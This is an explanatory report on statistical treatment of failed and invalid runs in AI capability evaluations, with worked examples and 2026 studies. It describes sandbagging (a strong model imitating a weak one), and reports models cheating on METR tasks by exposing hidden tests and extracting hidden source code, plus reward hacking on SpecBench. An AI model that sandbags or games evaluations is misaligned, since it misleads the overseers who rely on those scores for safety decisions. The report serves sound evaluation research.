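Suppose a model has an ability of 1 on the Rasch scale, and takes a benchmark of six easy tasks with a difficulty of −1 and four hard tasks with a difficulty of +1. If it tried, it would solve 88% of the easy tasks and 50% of the hard ones, for an expected score of 73%. Instead, it imitates a model with an ability of −1, which would solve 50% of the easy tasks and 12% of the hard ones. It solves three of the six easy tasks, and its runs on the four hard tasks crash for unrelated reasons.

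From the easy tasks, the evaluator estimates an ability of −1 and predicts a 12% chance of success on each hard task, giving an imputed score of about 35%. This may accurately forecast how the model would have behaved in the test, but it is less than half of the 73% the model could achieve. Excluding the hard tasks gives 50%. Even the worst-case range, from 30% to 70%, doesn't include 73%, because the three wrong answers on the easy tasks are still counted as genuine failures.

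No statistical method can distinguish an honest weak model from a strong one that imitates it perfectly using scores alone, however many there are, because both models would produce the same pattern of results. An imperfect imitation might produce odd patterns, such as solving hard tasks while failing easy ones. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* compares test models by whether they avoid such patterns, underperforming only on tasks that a weaker model would also fail.

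To detect sandbagging, evaluators need evidence from outside the recorded scores, such as a change in performance after training or signs of sandbagging in the model's internal activity. Repeating the run isn't enough, because the model can underperform again.

### Rerunning a random sample

For failures other than sandbagging, evaluators can estimate $q$ by rerunning a random sample under repaired conditions. They first sort the failures by cause and draw some from each group, so that a common cause doesn't crowd out the others. The sample has to be random within each group, since evaluators who choose the runs that look most promising will overestimate $q$. Each cause needs its own repair, and each repair can bring its own bias:

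| Cause of failure | Repair | Possible bias |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected request | Send it again later or through another provider | The other provider may serve the model differently |
| Memory or time limit | Raise the limit | Agents may use methods that the old limit ruled out |
| Answer cut off | Allow more output tokens | The model may benefit from longer reasoning on other tasks too |
| Refusal | Use a version without the safeguards, or train the model to comply | The training may teach the skill as well as unlock it |
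| Correct work rejected | Repair the grader and mark the old answer again | Reviewers may overlook bad work that the grader accepted |

In the last case, the evaluator doesn't need to run the model again. Terminal-Bench's version numbers now show whether a rerun is needed. The first number changes when the tasks or resources change and evaluators have to rerun the models, and the second changes when regrading the existing runs is enough.

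Suppose an evaluation has 300 runs, of which 240 gave valid results with a success rate of 60%. The other 60 consist of 30 rejected requests, 20 timeouts and ten refusals. The evaluator repairs and reruns ten from each group, and six, two and four of them succeed. Weighting each group by its size gives

$$q=\frac{30\times0.6+20\times0.2+10\times0.4}{60}\approx0.43.$$

The 60 failed runs would thus have produced about 26 successes. Adding these to the 144 observed successes gives an overall success rate of 56.7%, with an uncertainty of roughly four points in either direction from sampling the failures. Before the reruns, the score could have been anywhere from 48% to 68%. The 30 extra runs cut the width of that range by more than half, though ten runs per group are too few to estimate any single cause precisely.

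The evaluator should also rerun a random sample of the valid runs, including successes, under the same repaired conditions. If the success rate stays near 60%, the repair probably hasn't changed the difficulty of the test. If it rises clearly above 60%, as it may have done in Anthropic's experiment when the memory cap disappeared, the reruns overstate $q$ for the original setting.

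## What can be said about a prompt or tool setting that gave no result

Rerunning a sample of failures works when the evaluation also produced valid runs under the same setting. If every run in a setting fails, the missing share $m$ is 1, there are no valid runs to calculate $p$ from, and the worst-case range for that setting is 0% to 100%. A more precise estimate has to use results from other settings.

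Suppose an evaluator tests a model on 100 tasks with two prompts, one plain and one asking for step-by-step reasoning, each with and without tools. When the evaluator combines the step-by-step prompt with tools, the model writes all its tool calls in a format the scaffold can't read, and every run fails.

| | No tools | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 20% | 40% |
| Step-by-step prompt | 30% | No valid result |

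If the evaluator enters a zero in the empty cell, the average is 20% with tools and 25% without them, so tools appear to lower the score by 5 points. The step-by-step prompt appears to lower it by 15 points. But where the table allows a direct comparison, tools raised the score by 20 points and the step-by-step prompt raised it by 10.

Leaving the cell out also distorts the averages. Tools appear to add 15 points, but the step-by-step prompt appears to have no effect, because both prompts average 30%. Only the plain prompt's average includes a result with tools, which raises it. The evaluator can avoid this by comparing only cells that differ in a single respect.

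The as-run score of zero is correct for anyone who will use exactly this prompt, tool set and scaffold. It doesn't show what tools contribute, and it isn't an upper bound on what the model can do, since the model solved 40% of the tasks with the plain prompt.

### Predicting the fourth cell

The simplest prediction adds the two separate gains to the starting score: 20% + 10 + 20 = 50%. An evaluator can instead add the gains in log-odds, as item response models do. The odds of success are 1/4 with the plain prompt alone. The step-by-step prompt multiplies them by 12/7 and tools multiply them by 8/3, so the predicted odds are

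$$\frac{1}{4}\times\frac{12}{7}\times\frac{8}{3}=\frac{8}{7},$$

which is a success rate of about 53%. Someone could also multiply the success rates themselves. The prompt raises the rate by a factor of 1.5 and tools double it, which gives 60%.

All three methods assume that the prompt helps as much with tools as without them, but they measure "as much" differently. On the ordinary percentage scale, the true score is

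$$R = 50\% + I,$$

where $I$ is the *interaction*, the amount by which the combined effect of prompt and tools differs from the sum of their separate effects. The evaluator needs all four cells to calculate $I$. With three, it could be anything from −50 to +50 points.

The score could plausibly be above or below 50%. Reasoning step by step might help the model plan which tools to use, which would push the score above 50%. Or the prompt might mainly prevent arithmetic slips that a calculator would have prevented anyway, which would leave the score near 40%. The prompt might even lead the model to describe commands in its explanation instead of issuing them. The malformed calls are some evidence of such a problem, since the model wrote usable calls with the plain prompt, but they could also come from a trivial formatting error.

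The prediction would be imprecise even if $I$ were known to be zero, because it combines the sampling errors of three scores. If each cell used a different sample of 100 tasks, the prediction's standard error would be about 8 points, compared with 5 points for measuring a score of 50% directly. Using the same tasks in every cell would usually reduce the error, but the interaction would still be unknown.

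### How far settings move scores

Settings can greatly affect a model's score. Epoch AI reports that changing the scaffold on SWE-bench Verified moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open model, by up to 15.

The choice of API can also affect results. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reports a difference of 23 points on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents, between its own API and ChatCompletions, a format that OpenAI introduced and most providers now support. OpenAI reports a gain of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer Responses API. Both figures come from developers reporting on their own products, but there is a reason to expect such differences. Epoch AI points out that some providers offer only part of a model's features through ChatCompletions, so an evaluator who uses it for convenience may be testing a reduced version of the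 model.

Comparisons published in 2026 show effects of similar size. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites Claude Opus 4.5 scores of 45.9% with a standardised scaffold called SEAL and 55.4% with Claude Code on SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench. The paper also reports differences of up to nearly 48 points for a single model on SWE-bench Verified Mini. That benchmark has only 50 tasks, so scores are noisy, but chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large.

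Stronger models may depend less on their scaffolds. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, collected SWE-bench scores that ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, depending on the scaffold, but only from 73.2% to 77.6% for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. Part of this smaller difference may come from the models rather than the scaffolds, because the lowest score belongs to Opus 4 and at least one of the higher ones to Opus 4.5. The narrow range may also be specific to this benchmark, where the newer models already solved most of the tasks.

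Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, found no such general pattern in a controlled experiment on a different benchmark. The experiment tested five models on 139 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, with three attempts at each question. Each model used three scaffolds: ReAct, which alternates between reasoning and acting; Planner-Actor-Rater, which divides the work among three roles; and planner-then-executor, which writes a full plan before using any tools. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 had the largest gap between scaffolds, scoring 56% under ReAct and 84% under Planner-Actor-Rater, although Starace had predicted that the most capable models would be the least sensitive to the scaffold.

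This gap of 28 points depends on how the analyst treats failed runs. Anthropic's API sometimes returned an error code that its own published software couldn't process, and for Opus this mostly affected the two scaffolds that plan ahead. The figure of 28 excludes those runs. Counting them as wrong answers shrinks the gap to 14 points, which hides half of the scaffold effect. On the easier questions, where Opus did best with ReAct, counting the errors as wrong widened the gap from 3 points to 13, so most of the wider gap may come from the errors rather than the scaffolds.

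Excluding the errors may also be wrong, because they may have been more common on questions that require fetching web pages. On the harder questions, about 18% of the Opus runs with Planner-Actor-Rater didn't finish. That scaffold's advantage over ReAct was between 14 points, if all of those runs would have failed, and about 32, if all would have succeeded. Some of the advantage may come from the tools, since ReAct had a different kind of web access and no text editor.

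### Can another model's results fill the gap?

An evaluator can estimate a missing result from other models' gains in the same setting only if the setting affects different models in similar ways. Starace found significant differences between models under every treatment of the errors. On the easier GAIA questions, GPT-5.5 reached the highest score, 84.9%, with the planner-then-executor scaffold. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 22.6% with the same scaffold, about 23 points less than with its best one.

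*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) gives a smaller example from tau-bench's retail tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved one more task than Haiku 4.5 under each of three scaffolds, but three more under a fourth, which includes a few worked examples. A prediction of Haiku's score based on Sonnet's results would have been too high under that fourth scaffold. But the test was small enough that the noise in a single trial was about 13 points, so a gap of three tasks could be partly chance.

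The Spatial Competence Benchmark allows a more detailed test of this kind of prediction. Its 285 geometry and planning problems include packing blocks and reshaping terrain so that rain collects in the right places. *Spatial Competence Benchmark* (Vira and Harris, 2026) ran three models on each problem, once without tools and once with a Python interpreter and web search. The table shows how many percentage points each model gained or lost with tools.

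| Type of problem | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working out exact structure from rules (75) | +6.7 | −6.7 | −4.0 |
| Constructing shapes under constraints (171) | +4.3 | +12.3 | +15.0 |
| Planning sequences of actions (39) | −7.8 | +23.6 | −8.3 |
| All problems (285) | +3.2 | +8.8 | +6.8 |

Suppose all of Gemini's planning runs with tools had crashed. Gemini scored 39.0% without tools, and the other two models each lost about 8 points when given tools, so an evaluator would have predicted 31% for Gemini with tools. Its actual score was 62.6%, about twice the prediction. For the construction problems, the same method would have predicted 61.1%, close to the actual 63.7%.

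Agreement between the other models doesn't show which prediction to trust. Their gains on planning were almost identical, but the prediction was badly wrong. On construction, their gains differed by more than 10 points and the average happened to be about right. However, Gemini's planning gain depends on few problems, since about 20 of the 23.6 points come from one task, a snake game with 13 problems. Each problem had only one attempt, so a repeat could give a different figure.

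Vira and Harris also asked a language model to assign each low-scoring attempt to one of five types of failure. An "evasion" declines the task or returns something empty, while a "local-only" failure gets the parts right but violates a constraint on the whole. With tools, evasions fell from 68% to 44% of GPT-5.2's failures, and local-only failures became more common. For Sonnet, by contrast, local-only failures fell from 68% to 44% of failures, and the share of evasions tripled. Gemini's mix of failure types hardly changed.

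This weakens the case for filling in one model's missing results from another's, even when tools help both models by a similar amount on average. A complete but wrong answer is better evidence that a model couldn't solve the problem than an empty answer, which leaves the question open. If an evaluator measured how often GPT-5.2's failed attempts with tools would otherwise have succeeded, that rate would therefore be a poor guide to Sonnet's. The labels are also limited, because they come from a single judge and describe shares of the failures rather than of all attempts.

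Results don't transfer reliably between benchmarks either. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested six models and found significant interactions between scaffold and benchmark. A scaffold called map-reduce improved Claude Opus's performance on a test of factual knowledge about AI, the only significant change on that test, but had a different effect elsewhere in the study.

### What a statistical model can add

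Public leaderboards have many empty cells because running every model in every scaffold is expensive. On the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, only 56 of the 102 possible combinations of 34 models and three scaffolds have scores for CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce scientific results. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) fitted statistical models to nearly 30,000 runs from this leaderboard, covering 54 AI models and nine benchmarks. It separated lasting differences between the AI models from the effects of tasks, scaffolds and how well each model suits a scaffold.

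Their method can adjust for some of the gaps by using shared models and scaffolds. Its estimates of model ability agreed better with rankings on four outside benchmarks than simple averages did. The average rank correlation (Kendall's tau, where 1 is perfect agreement) was 0.79, compared with 0.46 for simple averages, although each comparison included only 6 to 20 models. A sparse table can therefore help identify which models are generally stronger.

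Estimating the score for one particular missing cell is harder. Suppose model A has run only in scaffold X and model B only in scaffold Y. If A scores higher, the difference could come from the model or the scaffold, and no analysis of those two scores can separate the two effects. Hardy and colleagues warn that statistical assumptions can still produce an estimate in such a case but can't replace the missing connection in the data.

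They also measured how similar the rankings of models are under two scaffolds on the same tasks. On their scale, where 1 means perfect agreement, the estimates ranged from 0.15 on Online-Mind2Web, a test of using websites, to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard. Predicting an empty cell from another scaffold's results is therefore much more reasonable on CORE-Bench Hard. The estimates are uncertain because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. For Online-Mind2Web, the 95% interval runs from almost zero to 0.58.

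### The best score is a lower bound, with some luck in it

An evaluator who wants to know the model's reachable capability can report the best result from the settings that worked, without predicting the fourth cell. A success rate of 40% with the plain prompt and tools shows that the model can do at least that well. A result in the empty cell might have raised this bound but couldn't have lowered it. A prompt or tool that isn't in the table might also have raised it.

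The best observed score can even understate what the model did in the test. Suppose that, of the 30 tasks the model solved with the step-by-step prompt, it failed 15 with the plain prompt and tools. It then solved 55 of the 100 tasks in at least one setting. Such a difference is plausible between scaffolds, since Hardy and colleagues found that scaffolds often change which tasks a model solves without raising its overall score. Someone who tried both settings could get the benefit of all 55 only if they could check the answers, because otherwise they wouldn't know which answer to use.

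Choosing the best of several noisy scores introduces an error in the other direction. Suppose a model's true success rate is 40% in all of four settings, and the evaluator tests each on a separate sample of 100 tasks. Each score has a standard error of 4.9 points, so the highest of the four will average about 45% by chance alone. With ten settings, it will average about 47.5%. Running every setting on the same tasks reduces this bias, because easy or hard tasks then affect all the scores together.

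Epoch AI saw differences of this kind when it tried several prompts and temperatures with GPT-OSS on GPQA-Diamond. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but the differences weren't statistically significant, and repeated runs of a single implementation varied about as much. The 80% score was probably due to luck rather than a better prompt.

The same bias can enter a ranking. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) explains that Epoch AI's Capabilities Index takes each model's highest score on a benchmark across settings such as reasoning effort and hosting provider. A failed setting therefore doesn't count against a model unless it is the only one. But a model tested in eight settings also has more chances of a lucky score than a model tested in one.

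The evaluator can remove the bias by choosing the setting on separate development tasks, as METR does, or by rerunning the best-scoring setting on new tasks. If neither is possible, they can reduce the lower bound to account for the selection. In the example, 40 successes in 100 tasks support a success rate of at least 32% with 95% confidence. Correcting for having picked the best of three settings lowers that to about 30%.

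### Settings that papers don't disclose

Readers need to know the setting to place a published score in such a table, but academic papers often leave it out. Gringras and Salahshoor searched a database of academic work from January 2022 to April 2026, found 112,303 candidate papers and identified 18,574 that evaluated language models in fields such as medicine, law, coding and education. The figures here come from the September 2026 version of their audit, which they first posted in May.

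| What the paper discloses | Papers to which this applies | Share that disclose it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether reasoning mode was on, in the abstract | 1,044 | 2.2% |
| Whether reasoning mode was on, in the full text | 524 | 21.2% |
| Whether the model had tools, in the full text | Papers on models that can use tools | 5.6% |
| Every setting that applied, in the full text | 3,052 | 1.18% |

Papers described the prompting strategy most often, in 71.9% of full texts. They reported scaffolding "quite rarely", though the audit gives no figure. The share of papers that disclosed every applicable setting rose from 0.6% in 2023 to 3% in 2026.

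These rates are somewhat uncertain because a language model extracted the information and the full text was available for only about a quarter of the papers, with medicine and education overrepresented. A paper that doesn't mention tools may not have used any, but the reader can't rule out that it used them without reporting it.

Missing details matter more when a paper draws a broad conclusion. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts state their conclusions about "AI" or language models in general. If such a paper tested one model with a plain prompt and no tools, its conclusion also covers models, prompts and tool settings that it didn't test. The audit can't show how many of these conclusions are wrong, because nobody reran the evaluations in better settings.

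The audit also predicts a score for a cell that nobody ran. It starts with Claude Opus 4.6's 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified and applies nine successive downgrades, such as an older model, a weaker scaffold and no tools. Multiplying their estimated effects leaves 12% of the original performance, or a score of 9.9%. Six of the nine effects are interpolations, and the other three also involve a change of model. Gringras and Salahshoor present the calculation as an illustration and acknowledge that in practice the effects interact and can compensate for one another. The calculation treats them as independent, so it has the same weakness as the 60% prediction in the two-by-two example, with nine factors instead of two.

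### Which cells to run

Which cells are most worth running depends on what the evaluator wants to learn. In the two-by-two example, the fourth cell is the obvious choice because only its result can reveal the interaction, and all three predictions for it are higher than the current best score.

Sending the same requests again would probably produce the same malformed calls, so the evaluator should first change the prompt or the scaffold's parser so that the calls work. A trial on 30 tasks would be enough to check the repair, but its standard error of about 9 points would be too large to distinguish a score of 50% from one of 40%. If the repair works, the evaluator should run all 100 tasks and also rerun the plain prompt with tools using the repaired parser, since some of its calls may have failed in the same way. Otherwise the difference between the two prompts' scores would include the effect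 of the new parser.

A table of five options, each on or off, has 32 cells. Testing the baseline and each option alone takes only six runs, but it can't show interactions. A seventh run with every option on provides a check. If its gain over the baseline is far from the sum of the separate gains, at least some of the options interact. If it is close, there may be no interactions, or they may cancel out. A carefully chosen half of the 32 cells is enough to estimate the effect of each option and every interaction between two options, provided that interactions among three or more are negligible.

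For an evaluator who wants to rank models rather than find the best score of one, Hardy and colleagues give a formula for the reliability of the ranking with $n_i$ tasks and $n_a$ scaffolds:

$$\text{reliability}=\frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2+\dfrac{\sigma_{IM}^2}{n_i}+\dfrac{\sigma_{MA}^2}{n_a}+\dfrac{\sigma_e^2}{n_i n_a}}.$$

Here $\sigma_M^2$ is the variance from lasting differences between models, $\sigma_{IM}^2$ is the variance from different tasks suiting different models, $\sigma_{MA}^2$ is the variance from different scaffolds suiting different models, and $\sigma_e^2$ is the remaining variance. Adding tasks shrinks the second and fourth terms of the denominator but not the scaffold term.

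Suppose the first three variances are all 1 and the last is 3.3. Running each model on 50 tasks in one scaffold gives a reliability of 0.48, and using ten times as many tasks raises it only to 0.50. Running ten tasks in each of five scaffolds, which also takes 50 runs per model, gives 0.73. From the actual data, Hardy and colleagues estimate that an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise reliability by at most 0.10 on any of the nine benchmarks. On Online-Mind2Web, it would rise from 0.148 to 0.153.

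When the budget doesn't allow several scaffolds for every model, at least one scaffold should be used with all of them so that any two models can be compared. Epoch AI considers a single standard scaffold usually sufficient for comparing models, but recommends leading products such as Claude Code for finding out what the best systems can do. The results of Hardy and colleagues suggest more caution about comparing models with a single scaffold on benchmarks where the ranking changes with the scaffold. Starace recommends running at least one alternative scaffold, which will often show whether a score depends heavily on the scaffold used.

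If a cell in the results table stays empty, the evaluator should mark it as missing and report the number of attempts and why they failed. They can also publish a prediction outside the table, along with its assumption, for example "50% if the prompt adds as much with tools as without".

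## When the choice of treatment changes the conclusion

In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and produced three estimates of the same ability: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. All three came from the same set of runs and differ only in how METR treated the runs in which the model had cheated.

METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol included exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested in its ReAct scaffold. A run in which the model cheats has no valid result.

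### How METR fits a time horizon

The three estimates are 50% time horizons. To calculate one, METR first estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, usually by paying people to attempt it and averaging the successful times. It then runs the model on every task several times and fits a curve that relates success to task length. In the notation of METR (2026), a research note on the method, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$ is

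$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\ln h-\ln t)}}.$$

The slope $\beta$ determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When $t=h$, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is 50%, so $h$ is the time horizon. The formula is like an item response model with the logarithm of task length as the difficulty. The time horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks a model can handle, not how long it can work alone. Agents typically finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do.

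The suite has about 230 tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged it in January, the number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to only 31. No task is longer than 30 hours, so an estimate of 270 hours is at least nine times the length of the longest task. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

### Three treatments of the same runs

| Treatment of the cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Assumption about honest attempts |
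|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | None would have succeeded |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | They would have gone like the remaining runs on tasks of the same length |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None published | All would have succeeded |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which suits a measure of as-run performance better than one of reachable capability.

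An invented example shows how the three treatments can produce such different numbers. Suppose a model solves 90% of one-hour tasks and makes 24 attempts at 16-hour tasks. Six attempts succeed without cheating, six fail, and the model cheats in the other 12.

| Treatment of the 12 cheating runs | Success rate at 16 hours | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 6 of 24 (25%) | 6.3 hours |
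| Discard | 6 of 12 (50%) | 16 hours |
| Count as successes | 18 of 24 (75%) | 256 hours |

The success rate rises by 25 points from each row to the next, but the time horizon grows 2.5-fold and then 16-fold. In the last row, the odds of success fall from 9 to 1 at one hour to 3 to 1 at 16 hours, which is halfway to even odds on the log-odds scale. The curve therefore reaches 50% when task length increases by another factor of 16, to 256 hours. No task in the example is longer than 16 hours, so the estimate relies on the assumed shape of the curve beyond that length.

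Discarding the cheating runs also leaves little data on long tasks. With 12 valid runs on 16-hour tasks, sampling error in those runs alone gives a 95% interval from about 6 to 300 hours. With ten times as many, the interval would be about 11 to 27 hours. Real intervals are wider because attempts at the same task tend to have the same outcome. METR found that GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, and always failed another third.

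If a model cheats in every attempt at a task, discarding those attempts removes the task from the analysis. This appears to have happened with GPT-5.6 Sol, since discarding its cheating runs left METR with no data on several informative long tasks. Losing the same number of one-minute tasks would have mattered far less, because almost any leading model solves them. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work.

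Cheating also seems to be more common on long tasks, where losing data harms an evaluation most. *SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, measures reward hacking, or exploiting the scoring instead of doing the intended work. The largest gap due to reward hacking was 21 percentage points on tasks with a reference solution under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks above 25,000 lines. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) also describes cheating in apparently successful runs on its long tasks. On tasks of eight hours or more, at least 16% of such runs involved cheating, according to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026), an automated summary of the METR study.

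A few long tasks can have a large effect on the estimate, even without a dispute about cheating. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours, according to Understanding AI. When METR left out the public tasks, about 15% of the suite, its estimate for that model fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from five machine-learning tasks in a set called RE-Bench. Other models' horizons generally changed by only 5–10%. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which fits the same kind of curve to mathematics problems, also cautions that a horizon depends on the mix of attempts available for each model.

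Counting a missing run as a failure can also raise a time horizon, though it can never raise a success rate. When METR replaced all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with successes, the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The formula gives a failure on a very easy task such a low probability that fitting it flattens the whole curve. For a model that still does well on the longest tasks, a flatter curve reaches 50% success at a longer task length. A few crashes on trivial tasks, if counted as failures, could therefore make such a model look more capable.

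### What METR concluded about GPT-5.6 Sol

METR said that none of its three figures was a robust measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol's capabilities. It based its judgement of risk on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. These led it to believe that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet the Critical threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities.

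The trend helps somewhat in choosing between the estimates. METR's original plot showed the horizons of leading models doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that rate, if a leading model had a horizon of 12 hours in February, another might have one of about 24 hours in June. This makes 270 hours look implausible, but it doesn't settle whether 11.3 or 71 hours is closer to the truth. The trend is also poor evidence against a sudden jump, because extrapolating from it assumes the new model resembles its predecessors. The other benchmark scores came from the developer, which also had to approve METR's post, although METR says it didn't change any conclusions as a result.

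METR could have produced better evidence by closing the loopholes and running the affected tasks again, which would have shown how often the model succeeds on them without cheating. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety evaluation, recommends that reports state their rule for judging exploits and whether the behaviour persists after the loophole is closed. A different prompt might also help, since METR believes that the scaffold's prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often models cheat.

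METR has since enlarged its test. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents METR's new capability evaluations, which include tasks that take people far longer, as Newsroom America reports. With more long tasks, each disputed run has less influence on the estimate. But if the pattern in *SpecBench* holds, longer tasks will also give models more opportunities to cheat.

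### The similar split for GPT-5.4

The same problem arose on a smaller scale with OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.4. Smith reports in *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code* that the model's time horizon was about 5.7 hours if cheating counted as failure and about 13 hours if it counted as success. Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was about 12 hours, so GPT-5.4 ranks higher only if cheating counts as success.

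These figures may be unreliable because Smith's article is labelled "AI-Generated", relies on results shared by an unnamed observer, and wrongly describes the time horizon as how long a model can work on its own. METR's update log records only that METR added GPT-5.4 on 10 April 2026.

The treatment also changes the ranking of GPT-5.6 Sol. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that 11.3 hours puts the model roughly level with Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At 71 hours, it would be well ahead of Opus 4.6.

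### When the ranking hardly moves

On other benchmarks, the choice of treatment makes little difference. *Omni2Web* (Han, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models edit web pages from screen recordings in which a person speaks and points with the cursor. The benchmark has 918 requests and three parts: editing the page directly, writing out the person's instructions, and passing those instructions to a fixed coding model. The researchers scored refused, empty and unreadable outputs as zero, then recalculated every score without them.

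| Part of the benchmark | Models | Outputs scored as zero | Rank correlation between the two treatments | Largest change in a score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct editing | 15 | 133 | 0.989 | 2.21 points |
| Writing out instructions | 17 | 87 | 0.998 | 1.30 points |
| Carrying out those instructions | 17 | 87 | 0.998 | 1.27 points |

No model had more than 41 such outputs in any part, or 4.5% of the total, and the leader stayed the same in all three. (Two models have no score for direct editing because the input exceeded their context limits. Han and colleagues left those cells empty instead of entering zeros.)

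In the published scores for writing out instructions, leaving out the failures makes only one pair of neighbours change places, with MiniMax-M3 overtaking Qwen3.8-27B. In direct editing, MiniMax-M3 and MiMo-V2.5 each gain about a point and move past Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, which falls from ninth to eleventh although its own score stays the same.

Rankings are more sensitive to the treatment of failures when scores are close, as Han and colleagues point out. Claude Opus 5 had the most failures in direct editing, 41, and finished 3.8 points behind Gemini 3.5 Flash, which had none. Leaving out the failures reduces the gap to 1.6 points. Claude averaged about 50 points on its other outputs and would have needed an average of 85 on the 41 failed ones to draw level, so Gemini would probably have led even without the failures.

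On the task of writing out instructions, Claude had only four failures but trailed Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus by just 0.23 points. Claude would have closed the gap by averaging 53 points on those four outputs, and it averaged 49 on its valid ones. The four missing outputs could therefore have decided first place in this part, while the 41 missing in direct editing were unlikely to decide it there. Qwen's lead was uncertain anyway, since it was ahead of Claude in only 60% of the samples when Han and colleagues resampled the web pages behind the requests.

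Repairing Terminal-Bench 2.0 had a larger effect on scores. After Buchanan and colleagues fixed the 28 faulty tasks, scores rose by up to 12 percentage points across 19 agents. The rankings before and after still had a correlation of 0.958, which corresponds to a typical move of one or two places. In failed runs on the changed tasks, agents had used 28.8% of their tokens on work that the repaired benchmark shows to be solvable.

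### Rankings and levels

A rank correlation does not change when every model's score shifts by the same amount. If three models score 42%, 46% and 48%, and a repair adds 12 points to each, their order stays the same but all three now pass 50%, which matters if 50% triggers safety measures. A ranking that stays the same when the treatment changes is therefore no evidence that the scores are reliable.

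Whether the choice of treatment changes a ranking depends largely on which models the failures affect. A faulty grader can reject the work of every agent that attempts a task, so fixing it tends to raise many scores together. Refusals, cheating and unreadable answers are often concentrated in one model, so the treatment can change that model's score substantially while leaving the others unchanged.

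A high correlation between two rankings can hide a large change in one model's rank. When refusals counted as failures, Claude Fable 5 fell from second to 94th place on GPQA Diamond. If 100 models otherwise kept their order, the correlation between the two rankings would still be 0.95, almost the same as for Terminal-Bench. Someone choosing between Fable 5 and a competitor could not tell from that figure that Fable 5 had fallen so far. An evaluator can avoid this problem by publishing the largest change for any single model, as Han and colleagues did.

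### Decisions with a threshold

When a decision depends on whether a score passes a threshold, the treatment matters only if the threshold lies inside the range of possible scores. In the earlier example of 100 tasks with 20 failed runs and a range of 48% to 68%, a threshold of 40% or 75% gives the same decision under every treatment, but with a threshold of 50% the decision depends on the treatment.

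Suppose a company required extra security for models with a time horizon of at least 40 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would fall well below that threshold, at 11.3 hours, if cheating counted as failure, and above it under either of the other treatments. All three estimates would exceed a threshold of eight hours, but sampling error would leave some doubt because the interval around 11.3 hours extends down to five.

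A single success is enough to answer some questions, such as whether a model can break into a particular network. The UK AI Security Institute tested this on a simulated company network that it built. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and the earlier GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run that it finished. How GPT-6 Astra's unfinished runs are counted would affect its success rate, but not the conclusion that it can break into the network. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, so any technical failures among its attempts would matter more. The Institute stressed that its results show minimum capabilities, not upper limits.

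The choice of treatment is more likely to change the conclusion when models are close to a threshold, and companies have placed closely related models on opposite sides of one. In November 2026, OpenAI decided that GPT-6.2 Astra met the High threshold for AI self-improvement but GPT-6.2 Sol did not, according to the system card quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

### The cost of a miss and of a false alarm

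If a safety evaluation misses a dangerous ability, the developer may release a model that helps someone carry out an attack. If it raises a false alarm, the developer restricts a harmless model, loses money and deprives users of something useful. Many people consider a miss much worse than a false alarm.

Suppose $C_m$ is the cost of a miss, $C_f$ the cost of a false alarm, and $P$ the probability that the model's true score reaches the danger threshold. Releasing the model has an expected cost of $P\,C_m$, and restricting it has an expected cost of $(1-P)\,C_f$. Restriction is the better choice when

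$$P>\frac{C_f}{C_f+C_m}.$$

If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should restrict the model whenever $P$ is above 1/11, or about 9%.

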